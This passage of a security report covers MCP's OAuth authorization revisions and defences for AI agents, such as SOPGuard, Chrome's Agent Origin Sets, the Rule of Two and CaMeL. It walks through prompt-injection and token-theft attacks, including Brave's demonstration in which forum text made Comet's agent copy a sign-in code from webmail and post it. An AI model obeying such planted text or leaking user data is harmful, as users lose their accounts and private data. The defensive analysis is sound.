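| Content Security Policy | Firefox, 2011 | W3C, from 2012 | None | Cross-site scripting | Each site for itself |
| OAuth for Exchange Online | Optional by 2019 | IETF, 2012 | October 2022 to January 2023 | Password spraying | Microsoft |
| Sender authentication | Mid-2000s | IETF, 2006 to 2015 | February 2024 | Years of forged mail | Google and Yahoo |

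Every enforcer of a convention was a company that controlled something others needed, such as a browser, a popular interface or a mailbox. CSP addresses a serious problem and has a standard and support in every major browser, but no one enforces its adoption, and it has the weakest results in the table.

That finding follows partly from how this report defines a standard. A convention counts as standard here only if departing from it has serious consequences, so every successful case was bound to have someone imposing those consequences. The definition would allow that to be a government or a court, but in these nine cases it never was, although the US government pressed its own agencies to leave Basic authentication.

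Standards bodies mattered most where separate organisations had to build matching parts. A bank and a browser must agree on what "Lax" means, and thousands of mail systems must read the same DMARC record. The sender authentication specifications were finished years before Google and Yahoo required senders to follow them, and the two companies could hardly have imposed that requirement in a few months if every provider had checked mail differently. Site Isolation needed no such agreement. Vendors and standards bodies also overlapped, since Barth worked at Google when he wrote the same-origin standard and Hardt worked at Microsoft when he edited OAuth 2.0.

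Incidents had the most effect when a solution was nearly ready. Spectre brought forward a project that already had years of work behind it. Firesheep came out when certificates still cost money and most sites saw no reason to buy them, and it affected only sites with an obvious, embarrassing flaw to fix. But a frightening event may also persuade people to start projects that produce results much later, and a table of dates can't show that influence.

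The nine cases are a small sample, mostly of well-known successes, so any cause they share looks stronger than it is. Several causes also acted at once. Free certificates, browser warnings and the 2013 Snowden disclosures all pushed sites towards HTTPS in the same years, which makes their effects hard to separate. At least one vendor's attempt at enforcement also failed. Microsoft had the leading browser when Internet Explorer 6 began blocking cookies without a P3P policy, and sites got around the block with meaningless policies such as "HONK". The browser couldn't check whether a privacy policy was true, as it could check whether a connection was encrypted.

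### Google fails to remove third-party cookies

Google's plan for third-party cookies is a better test of a vendor's power, because Google controlled the browser and could enforce the change technically. A third-party cookie comes from a site other than the one in the address bar. If an advertising company has content on both a hotel's page and a newspaper's, its cookie lets it recognise Ruth on both.

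In January 2020, Chromium Blog's *Building a more private web* announced that Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies within two years. Some other browsers already blocked them. Google argued that blocking them without a replacement would push advertisers to more covert ways of recognising people, so it would first build alternatives, under the name Privacy Sandbox. One of these ran ad auctions inside the browser, so that advertisers wouldn't need to follow users from site to site.

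In January 2021 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into Google's planned changes to Chrome. Google also sells advertising, and the regulator feared that Google's rivals would lose the ability to track users while Google kept it, and that moving ad auctions into Chrome would let Google favour its own business where nobody could check. In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding promises from Google to consult other companies, involve the regulators in the design, not discriminate against its rivals, and limit its use of personal data in advertising once third-party cookies were gone (CMA, 2025). The CMA's *Investigation into Google’s ‘Privacy Sandbox’ browser changes* notes that ING Bank monitored some of these promises, and that the CMA never decided whether Google had broken the law.

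In July 2024 Google gave up its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome and proposed asking each user to choose instead. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) replied that its concerns remained. In April 2025 Google dropped the prompt as well. Chavez (2025) wrote for Google in *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome* that publishers, developers, regulators and advertisers had "divergent perspectives". In October Google retired most of the replacements for the cookies, which few companies had adopted, and the CMA released Google from its promises. All fifteen organisations that answered the CMA's consultation had opposed the release, mainly because they feared Google would change its mind.

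How much of this was the regulator's doing is unclear. The CMA never forbade the removal, and Google's commitments were meant to let it go ahead under supervision. But supervision took time and gave Google's opponents a formal hearing. MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments* quotes a co-founder of Movement for an Open Web, which had complained to the CMA, calling the outcome a victory. The CMA's summary of the tests also concluded that publishers would earn much less with the replacements than with the cookies, so they had good reason to resist whatever the regulator did. The UK's privacy regulator wanted a different outcome from the CMA and was "disappointed" that Google had abandoned the removal, according to AdExchanger's *The CMA wants updated Privacy Sandbox commitments from Google by next month*.

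The SameSite change was in the same January 2020 announcement from Google and succeeded within eight months. Sites that needed the old behaviour could keep it by adding a label to their cookies, and hardly anyone's income depended on leaving the label off. Removing third-party cookies would have taken income from Google's competitors without giving them an equally good substitute. Chrome's large market share helped Google make the SameSite change, because no site could ignore it, but it also gave the CMA its grounds for stepping in over third-party cookies.

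## How did AI agents come to use OAuth, and what would the rival proposals add?

Google could change the default for cookies because it controlled the leading browser, but Anthropic had no comparable control over AI agents when it launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. The first version had no authorization rules. An MCP server offers tools or data, such as a calendar, and an MCP client is the part of an AI application that calls them. In *MCP 2026-07-28*, Jaiswal (2026) explains that Anthropic designed the protocol for an application connecting to a server on the same computer. Such a server could take any key it needed from the computer's settings. Once companies put MCP servers on the internet, anyone who found a server's address could use its tools unless the developer had added their own protection.

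MCP's maintainers have since published four revisions, and each one changed the authorization rules.

### OAuth arrives, March 2025

The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog lists an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 among the additions in the revision of 26 March 2025. OAuth 2.1 is a draft that combines OAuth 2.0 with its later fixes. The framework required clients to use PKCE, a check that makes a stolen authorization code useless. Authorization was and still is optional, and the rules apply only to servers that clients reach over the web.

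Under the authorization page of the Model Context Protocol (2025), clients were supposed to look for the sign-in pages on the MCP server's own domain. For a server at `https://api.example.com/v1/mcp`, the client dropped the path and tried addresses such as `https://api.example.com/authorize`. The page allowed a separate authorization server, but this rule in effect made every MCP server act as one. A company that only wanted to offer a calendar tool seemed to need its own system for logging users in and issuing tokens.

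Eight days later, Parecki (2025), in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP*, argued that the burden was unnecessary because OAuth had separated the two roles for over a decade. He recommended an IETF specification called Protected Resource Metadata, in which a resource server publishes a file naming its authorization server. Work on it began in 2016, but the OAuth group adopted it only in 2023, and it became RFC 9728 in April 2025. Conventional applications had rarely needed it because their developers knew in advance which service they were connecting to.

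### A token for one server, June 2025

The MCP revision of 18 June 2025 adopted Parecki's separation by making MCP servers resource servers, which check tokens but don't issue them. According to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025), clients also had to specify which server a token was for, so that malicious servers couldn't obtain usable tokens.

1. Hotel Deals names Ruth's calendar provider as its authorization server.
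2. The assistant sends Ruth to the provider's genuine sign-in page, and she approves.
3. The provider issues a token, and the assistant sends it to Hotel Deals.
4. The thief uses the token to read her calendar.

This is the danger of bearer tokens that Hammer had warned about in 2010.

The June rules fix this vulnerability with a `resource` parameter, which the IETF had already standardised. The assistant identifies Hotel Deals in its token request, and the authorization server records this in the token as its "audience". The calendar server must refuse a token with any other audience. MCP servers must also not pass tokens they receive to other services. The protection works only if the authorization server acts on the parameter and the calendar server checks the audience.

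The revision came with a page of security advice about confused deputies. Some MCP servers connect an assistant to another company's service and use one client ID there for all their users. If Ruth has already approved that client ID, the service may skip its consent screen the next time. An attacker could register a client with the MCP server and send Ruth a link. Her browser would complete the whole exchange without showing her a consent screen, and the MCP server would send the resulting authorization code to the attacker. The advice is for the MCP server to get Ruth's consent for each new client before it forwards her to the service.

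### Clients that nobody has registered, November 2025

OAuth also assumes client registration, which makes an application known to an authorization server. A developer who wants to use Google's calendar signs up with Google and receives a client ID. With MCP, the user chooses the server, and the client's developer may never have heard of it. Parecki compares this with email, where Mozilla can't register Thunderbird with every mail server in the world.

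The March rules had recommended Dynamic Client Registration, in which a client sends its name and return address to an open registration page and gets an ID back. Kenton Varda, a Cloudflare engineer quoted by Willison (2025), said that "practically nobody" had implemented it before the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Wide use exposed its faults. A post on the official MCP blog explains that one person using the same application on a Windows machine and a Mac creates two registrations, so an authorization server could end up with thousands of records for one product. Anyone could also fill the server's database, because the registration page had to accept requests from strangers.

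Clients also chose their own names, so a hostile program could register as "Claude Desktop" and the consent screen would show that name. The 2017 worm had similarly called itself "Google Docs".

*Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, July 2025) proposed a different method, which the social network Bluesky already used. The client's developer publishes a small file at an https address, and that address serves as the client ID. The authorization server fetches the file when needed instead of storing a registration. It can also choose which clients to accept by domain, for example by accepting any client whose file is on `claude.ai`. MCP's revision of 25 November 2025 recommended this method.

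The file shows who controls a domain, but not which program is running on someone's computer. A desktop application usually receives its authorization code at a local address such as `http://localhost:3000`. A hostile program on the same machine can present the genuine application's client ID, listen at that address and collect the code. The consent screen would still show the genuine application's name. Carleton and Parecki left this problem open and noted that dynamic registration has it too. The application's maker could sign a short-lived statement vouching for each copy, but would then have to run a service that can tell genuine copies from fakes.

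The November revision also let servers request wider scopes when an action needed them, so clients no longer had to request every scope at the start.

### Checking who sent the code, July 2026

An assistant that works with dozens of authorization servers can confuse one with another. Suppose the thief behind Hotel Deals now also runs an authorization server.

1. The assistant sends Ruth's browser to the thief's sign-in address, along with its PKCE challenge.
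2. That address forwards her at once to the calendar provider, with the same challenge and a request for calendar access in the assistant's name.
3. Ruth approves, and the provider sends a code to the assistant's genuine return address.
4. The assistant's records show that it is dealing with the thief's authorization server, so it sends the code there, together with the secret that matches the challenge.
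5. The thief exchanges them for a token to Ruth's calendar.

PKCE doesn't stop this "mix-up" attack because the assistant itself hands over the secret. Under the revision of 28 July 2026, the client records which authorization server it chose before it opens the browser. The authorization server adds its own address, called `iss` for issuer, to the message that carries the code. If that address doesn't match the recorded server, the client must not send the code anywhere. But MCP still only recommends that authorization servers include `iss`, and if a server doesn't send it and hasn't announced that it will, the client goes ahead without the check.

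According to its changelog, that revision of the Model Context Protocol also deprecates dynamic registration, which stays available for at least twelve months, and forbids clients from reusing one authorization server's credentials at another. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes these checks as established OAuth practice that MCP has now spelled out for its own case.

### One connection from start to finish

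The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) page sets out the current sequence. When Ruth gives her assistant the address of her calendar's MCP server, the assistant sends a request without a token, and the server refuses it:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
    resource_metadata="https://mcp.calendar.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
    scope="calendar.read"
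```

The refusal contains the address of the metadata file and the scope that the request needs. The assistant fetches the file:

```
{ "resource": "https://mcp.calendar.example",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://login.calendar.example"] }
```

It then fetches a second file from `login.calendar.example`, which lists the sign-in and token addresses and states whether the server accepts web addresses as client IDs. This one does, so the assistant has nothing to register. As the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) page requires, its developer has already published a description at `https://assistant.example/client.json`:

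```
{ "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Trip Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant.example/callback"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none" }
```

The assistant records the issuer, makes up a PKCE secret and sends Ruth's browser to the sign-in page:

```
GET /authorize?response_type=code
    &client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Fclient.json
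    &redirect_uri=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Fcallback
    &scope=calendar.read
    &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.calendar.example
    &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
    &code_challenge_method=S256&state=x7Kq2
Host: login.calendar.example
```

The authorization server fetches `client.json` and checks that the `client_id` inside matches the file's address exactly and that the return address is on the list. Ruth signs in and approves. Her browser returns to the assistant with the code and the issuer's address. The assistant compares the issuer with its record, then sends the code, the PKCE secret and the `resource` value to the token address. It receives a token that should work only at `mcp.calendar.example`.

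If Ruth later asks the assistant to add her train to the calendar, the server returns a 403 error naming the scope `calendar.write`. The assistant goes through the browser step again and requests both scopes, so it keeps the one it had.

### How many servers comply

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected machines and confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools, 29% relied on fixed keys and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, and MCP makes authorization optional. But one was a company's internal customer database, exposed by mistake, with more than 5,000 records of names, addresses and phone numbers.

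Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Dynamic registration was flawed on 96.6% of the servers, and the protections for clients that can't keep a secret were flawed on 85.7%. The sample isn't representative, because the researchers chose only servers with dynamic registration that they could test from outside. One of their registration flaws, accepting any return address from an anonymous client, is also close to what open registration does by design. The 96.6% figure is therefore better evidence against dynamic registration, which MCP deprecated two months later, than against the people who run the servers.

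A larger but less careful count comes from Dreyer, an engineer at Arcade, which sells authorization tools for agents. In a conference talk, *Rules Are Not Suggestions* (2026), he reported that 94% of 41,924 MCP servers broke at least one requirement, though many of these failures had nothing to do with authorization, such as badly formed descriptions of a tool's inputs. About 22% of the servers written for the March 2025 rules or later used OAuth. In live tests, 67% of servers failed the check for the metadata file, and 22% didn't send the 401 refusal that starts the OAuth process.

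Hosting companies make a large difference to whether MCP servers require sign-in. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, reached 76 public servers. On Smithery, a platform that hosts MCP servers, 53 of 56 (94.6%) required sign-in, compared with 10 of 20 elsewhere. Smithery puts its own OAuth system in front of every server, so developers don't have to set it up. The sample is small, and developers who choose Smithery may be more careful anyway, but hosting platforms made a similar difference to the use of CSP. Sohail also notes that when a server requires sign-in, a scanner can't check its tool descriptions for malicious instructions.

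Faults in shared code spread the same way. *MCPGuard*, a study from November 2026, sent two kinds of malformed setup data to 32 servers from providers including Adobe, Google and Microsoft, and all 32 accepted both. The test didn't cover authorization, but the researchers had found a matching fault in the toolkits that developers use to build servers. Dreyer calculates that three frameworks account for 73% of servers, so a few fixes to those frameworks would reach most servers. He also thinks that servers ignore the rules because ignoring them has no consequences.

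### Who runs MCP now

In December 2025 Anthropic transferred ownership of MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and Block contributed an open-source agent called goose. Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft joined at the highest membership level.

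Those companies have most say over money. The foundation's governing board sets the budget, recruits members and approves new projects, while each project makes its own technical decisions. MCP had adopted formal governance rules two weeks before the transfer, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for November. Under them, maintainers serve as individuals and no company has a reserved seat, but lead maintainers can overrule everyone else. At the time of the transfer, the lead maintainers were the two people who had created MCP at Anthropic. The foundation protects other companies from a change of licence or ownership, but MCP's creators kept technical control.

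A small group of identity specialists has much of the influence over authorization. When Parecki (2025) announced the June revision, he thanked nine other contributors by name. He works for Okta, which sells login systems to companies, edits documents for the IETF's OAuth group and sits on the board of the OpenID Foundation. He co-wrote both the MCP proposal for client metadata files and the IETF draft it is based on. This overlap helps explain why MCP could adopt unfinished IETF work so quickly. It also means that the people judging whether OAuth suits agents have mostly spent their careers on OAuth.

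The foundation cannot make a server comply. It can publish tests and keep a list of servers, but only the companies whose AI applications use those servers could refuse to connect to the ones that fail the tests.

### What a token leaves out

Even a server that follows every rule gets little information about why an agent is calling, because scopes don't include a purpose. OAuth's extension for structured requests can narrow the access, for example to events on one day. But each service has to define its own descriptions, and a narrower description of the data still doesn't include the task.

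OAuth also handles chains of agents poorly. Suppose the assistant hands the hotel search to a specialist agent that another company runs. If the assistant passes on its token, the hotel service can't tell the two agents apart. If the specialist uses its own token, the record no longer shows Ruth. Under an existing standard for exchanging one token for another, the new token can list both agents. However, services must base access decisions only on the user and the current agent, and treat earlier agents as information.

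Such chains are already common. In Zhou and colleagues' test, 68% of the servers passed requests to another company's service. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes many MCP servers that get permission once, save it and reuse it for whichever agent calls next. On Ruth's computer, a program she had never approved could then use the access she gave her assistant.

The third gap is approval of a single action. Ruth may want to confirm a £140 hotel booking without allowing bookings in general. MCP now lets a server request this confirmation. The server returns a request for input instead of a result, the client puts the question to Ruth, and the client then repeats the original call with her answer and a block of data that the server supplied. According to *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), the specification requires the server to protect that block against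 tampering if it affects authorization, but only recommends giving it an expiry time and tying it to the user and the original request. It requires single use only where an action must not happen twice. If a server skips the recommendations, someone could attach Ruth's approval of the £140 room to a different booking.

### Six proposals

| Proposal | Main sponsor | Relation to OAuth | Problem it addresses |
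|---|---|---|---|
| AAuth (Hardt) | Dick Hardt and his company Hellō | A new protocol | Task, chains of agents, client registration |
| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | Engineers at Five9 and Bitwave | Extension | Users on the phone or texting |
| AIMS | Engineers at Amazon Web Services, Zscaler, Ping Identity and Defakto | Guide to existing standards | Identity of the agent |
| ID-JAG | Okta | Extension | Repeated consent screens at work |
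| Transaction tokens | The IETF's OAuth group | Extension | Chains within one organisation |
| A2A | Google | Accepts OAuth among other methods | Communication between agents |

**Hardt's AAuth** is the most ambitious of these. Every agent has an identity at a web domain and a cryptographic key, which it uses to sign each request. The service receiving the request can look up the agent's public key, so nobody has to register the agent first. If the service requires the user's permission, it gives the agent a signed statement of the access needed. The agent takes this to a server that represents the user, which obtains the user's consent and issues a token tied to the agent's key.

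The agent can also ask the user to approve a "mission", a description of what it is trying to do. For Ruth it might read "arrange travel and one night's hotel in Leeds for Thursday's meeting". Later requests refer to the mission, so her server can judge each one against it. This is the only one of the six proposals built around the task. Deciding whether a request fits a plain-English description still takes judgement, and a language model making that judgement could be open to prompt injection. Hardt once defended OAuth 2.0's removal of signatures, but signing is easier now that the IETF has standardised signatures for web requests.

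**Rosenberg and White's AAuth** shares only its name with the other AAuth proposal. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White designed it for agents that answer a business's phone, where the caller has no browser to show a consent screen. The agent asks for details such as a name and date of birth and sends them to the authorization server, which issues a token with narrow rights. Much of the draft concerns the risk that a language model might invent a plausible detail that belongs to another customer and so gain access to the wrong account.

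**AIMS**, the Agent Identity Management System, comes from a March 2026 draft submitted to the IETF. Anyone may submit a draft, so this doesn't imply that the IETF endorses it. AIMS treats an agent like any other program that a company runs in a data centre. The agent gets a short-lived cryptographic identity in place of a fixed key, then uses OAuth for access. The draft deliberately defines no new protocol, and instead explains which existing standards cover each step and where gaps remain.

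**ID-JAG**, short for Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, moves consent from the employee to the employer. Parecki (2026), in *Evolution, not Revolution*, starts from the number of consent screens that an employee meets when every AI tool needs access to every other application. The draft he co-wrote works as follows:

1. The employee signs in to the AI agent through the company's identity provider, the system that handles all its logins.
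2. The agent receives a signed token proving who she is.
3. The agent sends this token back to the identity provider and asks for access to, say, the company wiki.
4. The identity provider checks the company's policy and, if it allows this, returns a signed assertion, the ID-JAG.
5. The agent presents the assertion to the wiki's authorization server.
6. That server checks the signature with the identity provider's public key.
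7. It issues an ordinary access token.

The employee sees no consent screen, and the company can withdraw access centrally. MCP has adopted the method as an optional extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. The method suits Okta's business because the identity provider makes the decision, but it would work with any company's product. It doesn't help with Ruth's personal accounts because they have no administrator.

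**Transaction tokens** follow a request through a company's internal systems. When Ruth's booking reaches the rail company, a central service exchanges her access token for a signed one that lasts seconds or minutes and contains her identity, a unique number and details such as the train and the price. Each internal system passes it on unchanged. A compromised payment system couldn't invent a booking or alter hers because it can't forge the signature. An Amazon engineer has proposed adding the identity of the agent that made the request. But the tokens are only meant to work inside one organisation, and many agents work across several.

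**Agent2Agent (A2A)** is a protocol that lets agents assign work to each other. Google launched it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Each agent publishes a "card" listing its skills and the login methods it accepts, which can include OAuth. Agents obtain their tokens outside the protocol, so A2A doesn't specify what the receiving agent may do with them.

### Extend OAuth or replace it

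Parecki argues for extending OAuth. The abstract of his April 2026 talk acknowledges a strong urge to start again, but says "we cannot design away the fundamental relationships standards protect". Any new protocol would still involve a user, an application, a service and whoever grants access, and OAuth already defines ways for them to interact. Companies have also spent years connecting it to their login systems. When agents exposed a gap, MCP usually adopted a fix that the IETF had already written or begun, such as audience-bound tokens and issuer checks. GNAP's poor reception also suggests that a cleaner design matters little to providers that already run OAuth.

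The case for replacing OAuth rests on its complexity and its assumptions. Dreyer contrasts the three steps needed to use a fixed key with six stages of OAuth, most of them covered by separate specifications. Parecki's own talk ended with a list of seven documents. Developers who find this too complicated use fixed keys instead, which are worse, and the surveys suggest that many developers use them. Carleton and Parecki admitted that adding another registration method might make MCP's authorization more fragmented. The extensions also keep OAuth's assumption that a user approves categories of access in advance, but an agent often can't predict what it will need.

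Hardt proposes AAuth only for uses that OAuth serves badly, so the two sides disagree less than the names suggest. The evidence favours extending OAuth for accounts that people already have, because Google or Microsoft would gain little from a second system. The argument for extending it is weaker when agents deal with services that have no OAuth system. Developers there have to learn something new anyway, and a design that needs no registration and ties every token to a key may be no harder than OAuth. Signing each request would take little effort if a library did it, although OAuth 1.0's developers had also hoped that libraries would make signing easy.

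Neither approach has solved the problem of limiting an agent to its task. A protocol can carry a description of the task, but a service or a user's server still has to decide whether an action fits it. So far, no measurements show that AAuth's missions would stop more misuse than well-chosen scopes.

### Where things stood in December 2026

MCP's authorization rules are based on OAuth 2.1, which was still a draft when the IETF held its 127th meeting in November 2026. They also rely on the IETF's draft for client metadata files. MCP's maintainers knew the drafts could change and accepted that risk. Carleton and Parecki promised to follow later versions while limiting disruption to existing software.

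The OpenID Foundation was testing whether different companies' products work together. The test plan, *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event* (2026), covers client metadata files, ordinary OAuth access to MCP servers and the ID-JAG extension. Participants had until 16 October to show that at least one feature worked with another company's product, and the results are due at a conference on 7–9 December. A product counts as successful if one box in its results table is ticked, and the tests don't check whether features withstand an attacker. The surveys of servers don't show which parts of MCP's rules several companies have built, but these tests should.

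## Can agents be kept apart the way web pages are?

MCP's rules can ensure that a calendar token works only at the calendar server, but they don't control where the assistant sends the appointments after reading them. The same-origin policy doesn't either. An agent in a browser bypasses the policy without breaking it, because it isn't code from any site. It reads pages and clicks buttons with the user's logins, and the browser treats these as the user's own actions.

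The same-origin policy doesn't stop users from moving data between sites themselves. Ruth can copy an address from her email into a hotel's form, and the browser allows it on the assumption that she meant to. When an agent does the copying, the hotel's text, Ruth's email and her request all go into one language model. The browser still keeps the two sites' scripts apart, but text from either site can influence what the model does next.

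### The Comet case

In July 2025, engineers at the browser company Brave found a way to make the AI agent in Comet, a rival browser from the AI company Perplexity, act against its users. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* explains that Comet passed parts of a web page to its model without distinguishing them from the user's request, so the model could take a stranger's comment on a public forum as an instruction.

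In Brave's demonstration, the user asked only for a summary of a forum page. The agent then opened her webmail, where she was already logged in, collected a sign-in code and posted it where the attacker could read it. To each site, the agent looked like an ordinary logged-in user, and no script read anything across origins, so the same-origin policy had nothing to block. Chaikin and Sahib call that policy and CORS "effectively useless" against this kind of attack.

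Perplexity's first fix was incomplete. The hole seemed closed by 13 August, and Brave published its findings a week later, but it then discovered that Comet was still partly vulnerable.

Brave was building a competing agent, so it had an interest in the story, but university researchers later found similar weaknesses in other products. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with AI features. They stole data across origins through OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, and found that Comet, Chrome with Gemini and Claude for Chrome met the preconditions for such an attack. In these browsers, the same-origin policy protects data only as well as the model resists prompt injection. Brave, Edge and Firefox did better, but their assistants could do less.

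### Giving text an origin

If the agent carries data between sites, the browser could label the data instead of the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, do this with a tool called SOPGuard. Whatever the agent reads gets the origin of its page as a label. The agent may combine several pages in one sentence, so the label on new text is a set:

`origins(new text) = origins(source 1) ∪ origins(source 2) ∪ ...`

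Suppose Ruth's assistant uses her calendar and a hotel's page to write a note to the hotel. The note's label is {`https://calendar.example`, `https://hotel.example`}. When the assistant tries to type the note into the hotel's form, SOPGuard detects the calendar's origin in the label, pauses and asks Ruth to approve the transfer. If she does, the transfer becomes her own choice, and the same-origin policy has always allowed transfers that users choose to make.

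The hard part is working out which sources the agent used. Labelling every sentence with every page the agent has visited would be safe but produce constant false alarms. SOPGuard instead asks the model which earlier texts it drew on. Two of the three models tested closely matched human annotators, scoring at least 0.955 on a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect match. But the boundary then depends on the judgement of a model that an attacker may be trying to mislead.

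Wang and colleagues tested five agentic browsers without SOPGuard. The user first did something private on one site and then visited another, where an attacker had planted instructions. On forms that the attacker fully controlled, ChatGPT Atlas leaked the private data in 29 of 30 runs. BrowserOS, an open-source browser, also leaked data without any attacker. When the user asked it to summarise a page that embedded a page from another site and write the summary into a text box, it copied the embedded data every time.

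With SOPGuard, BrowserOS had no violations in these tests. It completed about as many tasks as before and took 2% to 6% longer. But SOPGuard checks only transfers between origins, so it wouldn't stop an agent from copying a private message into a public comment on the same site, or from following instructions in a fake review to buy something.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google's approach is to limit which sites an agent can use for a given task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the design, called Agent Origin Sets:

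1. The user sets a task, and the model proposes sites to use.
2. A separate gating function, which never sees web content, decides which origins are relevant. It puts them in a read-only set or a read-writable set.
3. Chrome shows the model only content from those origins. If a page contains an advert from another origin, the model doesn't see it.
4. The agent may click and type only on read-writable origins.
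5. If the agent wants to open a new origin, a checking model first decides whether it is relevant. Chrome also rejects addresses that the model has made up, because an address can contain private data.

For Ruth's trip, her calendar would be read-only and the hotel's site read-writable. A hostile hotel listing couldn't make the agent access her bank account, but it could still trick the agent into typing her appointments into the hotel's site, because the agent needs to read the calendar and type on that site. Origin sets reduce the number of places that data can leak from and to, but they don't block a leak between two sites that the task requires.

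Chrome has other defences for that case. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, receives a description of each proposed action but no web pages, and vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. Chrome also asks the user before the agent makes purchases, sends messages, or visits some sensitive sites such as banks. These checks rely on a model's judgement or the user's attention, so they are less certain to work than a fixed rule.

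The first version in Chrome is simpler than the design, because it tracks only the read-writable set. Google expected to tune the system once it saw how the limits affected users' tasks. Parker gives no figures for how many tasks the limits prevent.

*ceLLMate* (2025) puts the boundary at the requests the browser sends, since anything an agent does on a website ends up as a request. Each site publishes an "agent sitemap" explaining what its requests mean, such as which one places an order, and a policy for the user's task determines which requests the browser may send. This approach works with any agent, but it doesn't track what prompted a request. If Ruth's task allows a booking, the request can still go through after a hostile listing has altered it.

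### Sandboxes for coding agents

Coding agents work with files and commands, where web origins don't apply. A command the agent runs normally has all the rights of the user's account, so it could read the user's private keys and send them to a stranger.

An operating-system sandbox removes some of those rights. The agent's commands run in a restricted process, and the operating system checks each attempt to open a file or connect to a server. The sandbox might allow changes only in the project's folder and connections only to a few servers. The same limits apply to any programs those commands start, so the sandbox also restricts scripts whose effects an approval prompt doesn't show. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both offer such sandboxes.

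The sandbox doesn't check what an agent does within its limits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out secrets in a plausible message. An agent can also damage the project's files or write harmful code that the user later runs outside the sandbox. *Flowsh* (2026) proposes a shell for agents that also controls the flow of information.

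There are few measurements of how much sandboxes reduce the number of tasks agents complete. Network limits probably account for most of the reduction, because an agent that can't go online can't download a missing software package. Each server the user allows makes the agent more useful but gives it another place to send data.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Some protection is possible without tracking data or sites, by restricting which powers an agent has at the same time. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

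- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent shouldn't have more than two of these powers in one session without supervision by a person or some other reliable check. To steal Ruth's appointments through a hotel listing, an attacker needs all three, because the agent has to read the listing, have access to the calendar and be able to send something to the hotel. The rule builds on the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", a similar list of dangerous powers.

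The travel assistant in Meta's example searches the web and knows the user's private details, so Meta restricts its ability to take actions and communicate externally. A person confirms every reservation or payment, and the assistant can't visit web addresses it has composed itself. A coding agent can access and change live systems, so Meta limits its exposure to untrusted text by filtering what it reads according to who wrote it. An agent can also switch permissions during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens private files.

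The rule is easy to apply but crude. One hotel review makes the whole session untrusted, even if the review has nothing to do with the next action. For an assistant like Ruth's, the rule in practice means asking for approval, and Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly. Meta also accepts that the rule fits some popular uses badly, such as agents that work in the background. It published no measurements of the rule's drawbacks.

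### CaMeL and the separation of planning from reading

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, tracks individual pieces of data. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, one that plans and acts but never sees untrusted text, and one that reads untrusted text but can't act. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Applied to Ruth's hotel, the steps would be:

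1. The planning model sees only Ruth's request. It writes a short program that looks up Thursday's meeting, searches for hotels, picks one and books it.
2. Ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program. It tags every value with its source and with who may read it. The appointments get the tag "from the calendar, readable by Ruth".
3. The reading model extracts the price and address from each listing. If a listing contains hidden instructions, the model may return a wrong value, but it has no tools and can't change the program.
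4. Before the booking goes out, a policy written in code checks the tags of everything in it. If the special-requests box contained the appointments, the policy would refuse, because the hotel isn't among their permitted readers.

The tags are necessary because separating the models doesn't protect the data. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to find Bob's email address in a set of messages and write to him. An attacker who can post a message could plant a false address, and the assistant would send Ruth's message there while following the original plan. CaMeL can block the email because the address is tagged as coming from an untrusted source.

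A dishonest listing can still make its hotel look better than it is. CaMeL also checks each action only just before it happens, so an agent may work for hours before its plan fails at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore added a check of the whole plan before it starts. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which formalizes this kind of tracking mathematically, reports holes in CaMeL's defences and finds that some classes of tasks need softer protection.

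### What information-flow control costs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) gives the most detailed figures, for a related Microsoft design called FIDES. FIDES labels data by whether its source is trusted and by who may read it. If Ruth, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

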